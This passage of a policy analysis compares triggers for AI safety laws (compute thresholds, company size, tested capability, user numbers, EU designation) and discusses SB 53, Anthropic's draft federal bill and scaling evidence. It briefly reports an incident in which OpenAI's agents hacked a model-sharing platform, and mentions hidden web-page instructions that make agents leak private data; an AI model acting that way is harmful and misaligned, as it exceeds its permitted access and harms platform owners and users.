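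The business must tell people in advance that it plans to use the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out. The regulations gave businesses already using such technology until January 1, 2027 to comply. Separate regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Colorado's legislature passed its own law on high-stakes automated decisions in 2024.

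None of these duties depends on training compute. A landlord large enough to fall under California's privacy law would owe the privacy duties if it used a small statistical model, trained on a laptop, to reject tenants without human review. It would not owe them for using the most powerful model on the market to write apartment advertisements. By contrast, SB 53, which California passed the same year, covers the powerful model's developer but not the laptop model.

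California's two laws address different harms, so they don't contradict each other. But lowering a compute threshold can't replace rules on use, because reaching the landlord's tenant-screening model would require a threshold so low that it covered nearly all software that learns from data.

### What uniformity costs

Economists have a simple way to estimate how much a uniform rule loses by ignoring differences. Suppose each setting has an ideal level of strictness, for example the number of safety checks a system should pass before anyone uses it. Close to the ideal, one check more or fewer makes little difference, because its benefit roughly equals its cost. Further away, each extra miss costs more than the one before. A common way to represent this is to let the loss grow with the square of the distance:

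loss in one setting = ½ × k × (actual level − ideal level)²

Here k is the curvature, which sets how quickly the loss grows. The best uniform level is the average of the ideals, and the average loss at that level is:

½ × k × variance of the ideals

The variance is the average squared distance of the ideals from their mean. Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot ideally needs 2 checks and the hospital's needs 10, with a curvature of 1. The best uniform level is 6, which gives the shop 4 checks too many and the hospital 4 too few. Each loses ½ × 4² = 8, so the average loss is 8, which is half the variance of 16. A regulator that knew both ideals could avoid this loss by requiring 2 checks for the shop and 10 for the hospital.

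Because the distance is squared, the benefit of tailoring rules depends heavily on how far apart the settings' ideals are. With ideals of 4 and 8, the variance falls from 16 to 4 and the loss from 8 to 2. Separate rules for each sector would then bring a quarter of the benefit for perhaps the same effort.

Regulators don't know the ideal levels exactly. If a regulator sets a separate level for each setting and is right on average, but its errors have a variance of v, the average loss from tailoring is ½ × k × v. In the example, tailoring therefore beats the uniform level only if v is below 16, which means a typical error of less than four checks. If v is 9, the tailored rules lose 4.5 on average instead of 8, a saving of 3.5 per setting. But tailoring also adds the cost of hiring inspectors, writing guidance and settling disputes about which rule applies. If that cost is more than 3.5 per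 setting, the uniform rule is cheaper.

This comparison favors the uniform rule in one way, because it assumes the legislature picked exactly 6. If the legislature had picked 8, perhaps by copying another government's number, the shop would lose 18 and the hospital 2, for an average of 10. Tailoring would then be better for any v below 20.

A regulator that doubts its estimates can also tailor its rules only partly. When v is 16, full tailoring and the uniform rule both give an average loss of 8. If the regulator's errors are unrelated to the true ideals and it moves each setting halfway from 6 toward its estimate, the average loss drops to 4. Common duties with adjustments for particular uses can therefore do better than either one alone. Britain roughly follows this pattern, with shared principles that each regulator applies in its own field.

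The reasoning goes back to the decentralization theorem in economist Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. Oates showed that letting each district provide its own efficient level of a public service is at least as good as having a central government provide any uniform level, as long as central provision saves no money and one district's choice does not affect the others. The theorem becomes an argument for setting AI rules by use if each use is treated as a district.

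Both of Oates's conditions can fail for AI. Central provision can be much cheaper, for example when one test by a model's developer replaces thousands by the firms that build on it. And a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people far outside the setting where that person used it. The formula has a related weakness, because it treats four checks too few as no worse than four too many. If a shortfall were nine times as bad as an equal excess, the best uniform level would rise from 6 to 9.2, and most of the burden would fall on the clothing shop.

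### Harms that no sector regulator covers

Critics of a purely use-based system point out that no sector regulator oversees building weapons or breaking into networks. An employment regulator can inspect a hiring tool because an employer has deployed it openly, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will not register as a deployer.

In the white paper, the UK government acknowledged that, under its plan, many AI risks would not fit neatly within one regulator's remit and could go unaddressed. It proposed a central team to monitor them, including unlikely but very severe risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The team could recommend changes to regulators' remits but would not be a regulator itself.

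Defenders of use-based rules reply that an attack still has to be carried out in the physical world or on a computer network. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already available online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the cells and spreading the pathogen. Governments can regulate laboratories and suppliers, and network operators can repair their software. These defenses also work when an attacker uses a model that domestic rules can't reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the most advanced models come mostly from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, and that models with downloadable weights are difficult to control after release.

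Defenders can prepare for a new model only if they know what it can do. If it can find security holes much faster than the last one, hospitals and power companies need to know before attackers get access, and the only way to find out is to test the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to provide this early warning. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that discovers its model can attack networks must either hold it back or admit that it is releasing something dangerous. A strategy based on defenses where AI is used therefore still needs at least one rule for developers, requiring them to let someone test the model early enough for defenders to prepare.

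Britain has no such duty. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only because companies cooperate voluntarily. The committee lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and of legal powers to get access to models or stop a deployment. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause was part of a cybersecurity bill, so the country most committed to regulating uses was seeking power over model makers in order to deal with a harm that its sector regulators could not handle alone.

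This objection supports model-level duties for a short list of dangers that cross sectors, but not a uniform rule for every harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is already roughly that narrow.

### Models without a single intended use

The other main objection to rules based on use is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A law can classify a CV sorter because its maker built and sells it to sort CVs, but the same person may ask a general-purpose model about a rash, a rental contract and a cover letter in one afternoon.

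In its 2023 white paper, the UK government set out to regulate uses of AI, but it acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It thought specific regulation of these models premature, but suggested that the state could monitor them through the compute used to train them, perhaps with mandatory reports above a certain size, because compute was easier to assess than data or talent. The government thus turned to a measure of the model where it could not identify one use to regulate.

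Chatbots later exposed this kind of gap in British online-safety law. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other. The AI minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a chatbot which neither connects users nor searches the live web could fall outside all three categories. The government responded by seeking powers in another bill to bring such chatbots within the law. Supporters of sector rules can reasonably say the system worked, since officials found a gap and moved to close it. But under that system, a widely used product could be on the market before anyone settled which law applied to it.

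A use-based law can handle much of this problem by looking at what the deployer does instead of what the developer intended. A company that uses a general model to screen job applicants takes on the duties that apply to screening. Italy, France and Germany suggested something similar when they asked for a distinction between models and the general-purpose systems that people can apply to particular tasks. At least 13 British regulators have some role in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, so most commercial deployers already answer to a regulator.

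Rules set by use work less well when the public uses a developer's system directly, with no deployer in between. A hospital that buys a triage tool can test it on its own patients, and a health regulator can inspect the results. When a patient types symptoms into a general chatbot at home, the developer is the only institution involved, so a rule based on use has to place its duties on the developer.

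## The case for other triggers: company size, capability, reach and combinations

A law can impose uniform duties without using compute to decide which developers it covers. The main alternatives are the size of the company, what a model can do in tests, and how many people use the model. California's governor requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing what to measure. It also recommends having a way to replace the measure itself, as well as its cutoff, if it stops working.

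### Company size

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating developers by size. Under an entity-based rule, a feature of the company triggers the duties, which can cover all of the company's risky activities. The paper's sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count just the spending on compute.

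They argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that a new employee is a saboteur. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Under a law that assessed each model separately, regulators might find neither one alarming.

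An entity trigger also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes count. The European Commission treats everything a developer derives from one large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, as the same model. This gives developers certainty, but a greatly improved release may not legally count as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and also between those reports when they make a decision that could substantially increase capability or risk.

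Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines one by one, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A model in wide use faces new kinds of attack every month and needs constant monitoring, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think the banking approach fits better.

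A company knows last year's spending soon after the year ends, and the clause about planned spending lets the duties start earlier. Auditors and tax authorities already check company accounts, but someone still has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as general-purpose AI research. The sample clause defines such research partly by whether it aims to build models with abilities comparable to or better than a typical human's. An accountant could not judge that alone.

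California uses revenue as a trigger for its heavier duties. Revenue is easier to read from a company's accounts than research spending, but it is a worse guide to what the company is building. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing would have no revenue, even if it were training one of the world's strongest models, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

Cheaper chips also weaken a spending trigger less than a compute threshold, because they let more firms afford 10^25 operations but don't push more firms over $1 billion in spending. Caputo (2025) explains that compute thresholds once worked much like company-size thresholds, because scaling up pre-training was so expensive that the duties fell on the big companies best able to bear them. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending. If so, legislators who want to regulate large companies may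 have to write company size into the law.

One objection is that a developer could split into several companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They add that the split would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue.

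They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to smaller firms. They suggest a separate entity-based rule if only a manageable number of these firms build such systems. They also suggest large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. That is a good reason for an entity-based rule, but a small company with a dangerous model would still fall outside it.

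### Tested capability

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. The federal body would consult industry on the definition and update it regularly as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was originally meant to cover a handful.

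A capability trigger comes closest to what legislators worry about. If a law aims to prevent biological attacks, a test of whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen is more relevant than the number of operations used to train it or its developer's revenue. A good test could also cover a dangerous small model from an unknown firm and exempt a huge one with no dangerous abilities.

The Center also wants the category to stay small, which raises the same problem as tracking only the current leaders. If one model gives expert-level help with a cyberattack today and 50 do in two years, officials can keep the category small only by removing models with abilities that had alarmed them before. The EU Act has the same weakness because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

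Test results also come later than a compute estimate, and outsiders need access and specialist skills to check them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would reward developers for not testing their models. If two companies had equally capable models, one that tested for hacking skills and found them would take on the legal duties, while one that skipped the test would avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider discouraging such tests especially harmful because the public relies heavily on developers' own research to learn what the newest models can do. They would still consider extra duties for a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they urge caution while experts disagree about what evidence would show that.

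A law can remove much of this incentive by using compute or research spending as a first filter for who must test. The company could still test badly, but it couldn't escape the law by not testing. Any definition based on capability, including the Center's, needs such a rule, because otherwise either every developer must test its models or each developer decides for itself whether to test.

### Number of users

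An AI trigger modeled on the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, would measure how many people a failure could reach.

A system's reach matters for harms that don't require an unusually capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it reveals private information. If hundreds of millions of people and thousands of businesses rely on the same system, one vulnerability to such an attack could cause failures across the economy. Neither training compute nor a test for weapons knowledge would identify this risk.

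The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse because an attacker needs only one account. A biology model with 200 users that could help someone make a pathogen may be more dangerous than a chatbot with 100 million users who mostly use it for everyday writing.

A user trigger also applies only after release, and its accuracy depends on how people get the model. A company can count the accounts on its own service, and a regulator can audit that count. People who download a model and run it on their own computers, or who use it through another firm's product, are much harder to count. A user trigger would therefore tend to undercount the users of downloadable models, which a developer can't withdraw if something goes wrong.

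The EU AI Act uses reach in a more limited way. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption doesn't impose any duties by itself, but the European Commission can consider it when deciding whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied this criterion for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

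### Designation below the EU's compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a model below 10^25 FLOP to the systemic-risk class on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the cost, time or energy that training took
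- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex therefore includes every trigger discussed so far except company size. It has no formula for weighing them, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A developer below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission or carry out the safety duties until its model is designated, when it takes on the same duties as a developer above the threshold. Article 52 lets it ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

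The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP as of early December 2026. Its announcement that enforcement was about to begin, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions no designation. The Commission's account of its enforcement powers doesn't mention one either, and describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the developers of the most advanced models as its preferred first step. The Commission's page on Article 52 also doesn't link to a list of systemic-risk models, but this is weak evidence because the list should also include the many models above the threshold.

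Several signs suggest that designation has not been a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had moved further rules on the designation criteria down the Commission's list for the year. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, about safety incidents.

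Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they defend the EU threshold, but the Commission has apparently never used it. Nobody knows how quickly officials would notice a small but dangerous model or how long a decision would take.

### Requiring both triggers or either one

A law can impose duties only on developers that meet both of two triggers, or on those that meet either one. Requiring both reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and accepting either does the reverse.

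Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute trigger covers 8 of the dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. A company-size trigger covers 7 of the dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. For each group of models,

number that meet either = number that meet compute + number that meet size − number that meet both

The compute trigger misses 2 dangerous models and the size trigger misses 3. A law that requires both triggers misses every model that either one misses, which is at most 5, so it covers between 5 and 7 of the dangerous models and at most 30 harmless ones. A law that accepts either trigger covers between 8 and 10 of the dangerous models, but also between 40 and 70 harmless ones.

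The second law's advantage depends on how often the two triggers miss different models. If a small firm builds a dangerous model cheaply, the model falls below the compute threshold and the firm falls below the size threshold, so a law that accepts either trigger still misses it. A capability test or a power to designate individual models could catch it, because neither depends on how much the developer spent.

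California's heavier duties and South Korea's safety duties both depend on meeting every condition, while the EU accepts either high compute or designation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed design in which a single model brings the whole company under the law. For example, a developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP would have duties covering its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI, including activities unrelated to that model. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the problems of measuring compute.

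### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill written by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The draft would cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

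EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation because of the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control over AI. These are reasons for a law, but they don't explain the choice of 10^25 as a threshold.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of a post in which David Sacks objected to the bill. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also questioned whether 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier, a point he repeated in November.

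Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at that level in the tens of millions of euros. A well-funded start-up could raise that much then, and the price of computation has fallen since. A threshold of 10^25 alone would cover many companies that are far behind the leading developers.

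But Anthropic proposed to cover only large developers, so whether Sacks is right about start-ups depends mostly on how the law defines "large". If Congress copied California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have no duties under the law, however much compute it used. It would be covered "eventually" only if its revenue grew 25-fold, and by then it could probably afford to comply. If the definition also counted money raised from investors, or set a much lower figure, the law would cover many more start-ups and Sacks's objection would be much stronger. With a high revenue test, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mainly bring in more of the large companies' models.

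Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. According to TechSpot, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This complaint is about when the government may intervene, so changing the compute threshold would not address it.

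Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product can sue the company that made it. The EU's new strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability rules don't require anyone to predict which models are dangerous, and they can apply to companies of any size. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a start-up with $20 million could not compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. The threat of damages therefore gives a small company less reason than a large one to prevent the worst outcomes.

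### Two companies under each trigger

Suppose a small firm has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm has $20 million in annual revenue, spends $80 million a year on AI research and has 300,000 users in the EU, including 2,000 businesses. Tests find no dangerous abilities in its model.

A large firm has $40 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI research. It has 60 million monthly users in the EU, including 50,000 businesses. It trained its flagship model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a more efficient model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Tests show that the more efficient model gives expert-level help with cyberattacks.

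| Trigger | Small firm's model (3 × 10^25) | Large firm's model (8 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25, as in the EU | Yes, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | No |
| Compute above 10^26 | No | No |
| Company revenue above $500 million | No | Yes |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capability in tests | No | Yes |
| At least 45 million EU users | No | Yes |
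| Designation by the European Commission | Unnecessary, since compute already triggers the duties | Possible, because of its abilities and reach |
| Compute above 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25 or revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Any company with a model above 10^26 | No | Yes, because of the flagship model |

The EU's compute threshold covers the harmless model and misses the dangerous one, while triggers based on company size or user numbers cover only the dangerous one. If the capability test results were reversed, only the compute threshold would cover the right model out of these three. A trigger based on the capability test covers the right model in both cases, provided someone has run the test competently.

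A rule requiring both 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue would cover neither model, regardless of which is dangerous, because the small firm has too little revenue and the large firm's model used too little compute. This combination is the closest to Anthropic's proposal if Congress used California's revenue test. It would protect the start-up, as Sacks wants, but it would also miss an efficient and dangerous model from one of the largest developers.

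Under EU law, the small firm could argue that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones. It would probably have a strong case, since the leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP, but it would owe the systemic-risk duties until the Commission agreed. The large firm would owe none of those duties for its smaller model unless the Commission designated that model. Measurement error could also matter for the large firm, because the Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, and a total 30% above 8 × 10^24 would be 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

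## Whether training compute still tracks what a model can do

Efficient but dangerous models like the large firm's would be a minor problem for compute thresholds if they were rare. How rare they are depends on how closely a model's abilities still track its training compute. This is the first factual question that supporters of the different triggers disagree on.

The case for compute begins with the scaling laws that link training compute to a model's loss. In their simplest form, as Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), they follow a power law:

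loss ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent b sets how fast the loss falls, and the coefficient a depends on the training methods and data. A regulator who uses compute to predict ability therefore assumes that a is roughly the same for every developer and that loss predicts what the finished model can do well, but both assumptions have become less accurate.

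### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, for example by cleaning the training data or changing the model's design. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that once took C operations takes this many after t years:

C ÷ g^t

Suppose g is three. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A developer could then train a model with that ability while staying well below both the EU and American thresholds. The required compute falls from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 3.3 years if g is two, 2.1 years if it is three and 1.4 years if it is five. Three is only an illustration, though Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN's post on LessWrong, guesses that new methods gave Anthropic roughly a threefold gain in 2026.

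The leading developers don't respond to better methods by training smaller models. They combine the methods with more chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which makes it grow fourfold a year. Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the largest training run is exactly that size, and both trends then continue:

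| Years since lawmakers set the threshold | Compute for an ability that first took 10^26 | Largest training run | Threshold as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.6% |

After three years, the threshold covers models trained with less than 2% of the leading model's compute, many of which are probably far less capable. It also misses any model that used between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations to reach the ability that originally required 10^26. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the weaker models but also miss more of the efficient ones.

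This is why people who accept the same facts want to move the thresholds in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to identify the current leaders, while Anthropic would lower the American one because it worries about capable models that fall below it.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

After pre-training a model on text, developers put it through reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pre-training loss reflects nothing the model learns at this stage, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories could pace their work by adopting common limits based partly on loss.

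*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

These figures concern loss, so they don't transfer directly to compute thresholds. The American state laws count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight whether it is used for reinforcement learning or pre-training, and the two may not add the same amount of ability. A developer could move computation from one stage to the other and get a much better model without changing the total that the laws count.

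Some of o1's lead also comes from the inference compute it uses to work through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. No enacted compute threshold counts inference compute, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in Britain's emerging voluntary code. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari gives no experimental evidence for this hundredfold reduction, so it shows how training compute could understate a model's abilities but not by how much.

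Simple arithmetic shows why repeated attempts can matter so much. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts. If the model has 37 billion active parameters and each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, the 50 attempts take about 3.7 × 10^16 operations. That is roughly a hundred-millionth of the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train the sparse model of that size described earlier.

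The formula exaggerates the benefit, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked. That is easy for a software attack, where the attacker can see whether it got into the system, but much harder for a plan to grow a pathogen, which may take weeks of laboratory work to check. Inference compute therefore probably weakens a training compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

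Lawmakers could not make a compute threshold track what a model can do by adding inference compute to the total. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A popular homework chatbot might reach that point quickly, while an attacker's 50 attempts at a task would barely change the total. The total mostly measures how many people use a model. The compute used on a single task is more relevant, but whoever runs the model chooses that after training.

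The law can respond in at least two ways. It can require developers to test their models with generous amounts of inference compute, so that the results include what a determined user could achieve. It can also regulate the companies that run models. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and judges that 15 of them could use technology already in production at commercial providers. Ansari rated them alone, but a second rater who repeated seven of the ratings agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two.

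Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and many lose their effect when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware. Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training, because a cloud company rents training clusters to a few large customers but may receive millions of small automated inference requests. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" and add duties for inference.

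Ansari also writes that, because of these changes, the claim that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier". The evidence on reinforcement learning supports this, but a first filter only needs compute to sort models roughly by capability.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct evidence on this point is a statement that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made on December 4, 2026. IT之家's Chinese report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), describes him as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced frontier AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. According to backslashN, the company clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

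McCandlish attributes much of AI's recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an important basis for AI development, but he wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

He didn't say which models were below 10^26 or give figures for any of them. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above the threshold, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If so, the American threshold still covers the company's best models but misses those just behind them. Nesov also points out that nobody outside the company knows what kind of operation it counted. Chips can do arithmetic at least twice as fast on less precise numbers, so the same FLOP total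 can represent quite different amounts of hardware.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. Nesov had earlier estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If his new guess is right, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high. The pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues compared were much closer, but a regulator can get that accuracy only with reliable information about a model's size or the chips used to train it. Leading laboratories usually keep those details secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that even this partial disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic.

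SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below this threshold in order to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

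Anthropic has an interest in this debate. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and the new figures help to justify that change. But McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He can't be sure, since he doesn't have their data either.

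If he is right, a threshold also treats competitors unequally. Suppose two firms train equally capable models, one with 6 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.2 × 10^26. American law covers only the second model, although it is no more dangerous than the first and its developer just trained it less efficiently.

California has since begun to consider a broader approach. In November 2026, after consulting four outside experts, the state's Government Operations Agency released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Under the main recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. None of these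 recommendations sets a new figure for the compute threshold.

If "all AI companies" is meant literally, a start-up with a small model would have duties that SB 53 now exempts it from. That would close the gap McCandlish describes but also remove the protection for small developers. If California wants to exempt small firms from the more expensive duties, it will still need some number or test to identify them.

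### Counting the models above each threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, whether or not they are close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and 81 will have used more than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. Their estimates for the American threshold range from 45 to 148 models.

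They first project that the world's total computing for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of that computing to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023, and count how many models exceed each threshold. The count depends heavily on the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run, which they vary from 5% to 50%. When that share is small, many developers can afford a run of similar size.

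Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's April 2025 figures of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025 is consistent with this, since the April figure was rounded and two more months had passed.

The projections for 10^26 are harder to compare, because Epoch AI gives figures for 2027 (about 30 notable models) and 2030 (more than 200) but not for 2028. Steady growth between those dates would be about 1.9-fold a year, which implies roughly 56 models at the end of 2028 if "by 2027" means the end of that year, or 106 if it means the beginning. Kumar and Manning's median of 81 is between the two. They built their forecast on Epoch AI's database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

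That database includes only notable models, such as those with many users or a high training cost, so it misses others, which biases the forecast downward. Anthropic's disclosure suggests there may also be an error in the other direction. When companies keep their compute secret, a database relies on outside estimates, and if those are often too high, some models that appear to be above 10^26 are actually below it.

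Neither forecast is a count of the models the law will cover. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China and might not treat an image generator as general-purpose. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could add to the number of models covered.

The forecasts are still good evidence that a threshold of 10^25 will no longer single out a small group of models. Even at the low end of their range, 103 models would be above it by the end of 2028. Some of these will be old models that hardly anyone uses, but the Commission would have to decide on each request for an exemption, which is work the threshold was supposed to spare it.

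### Hooker's critique two years later

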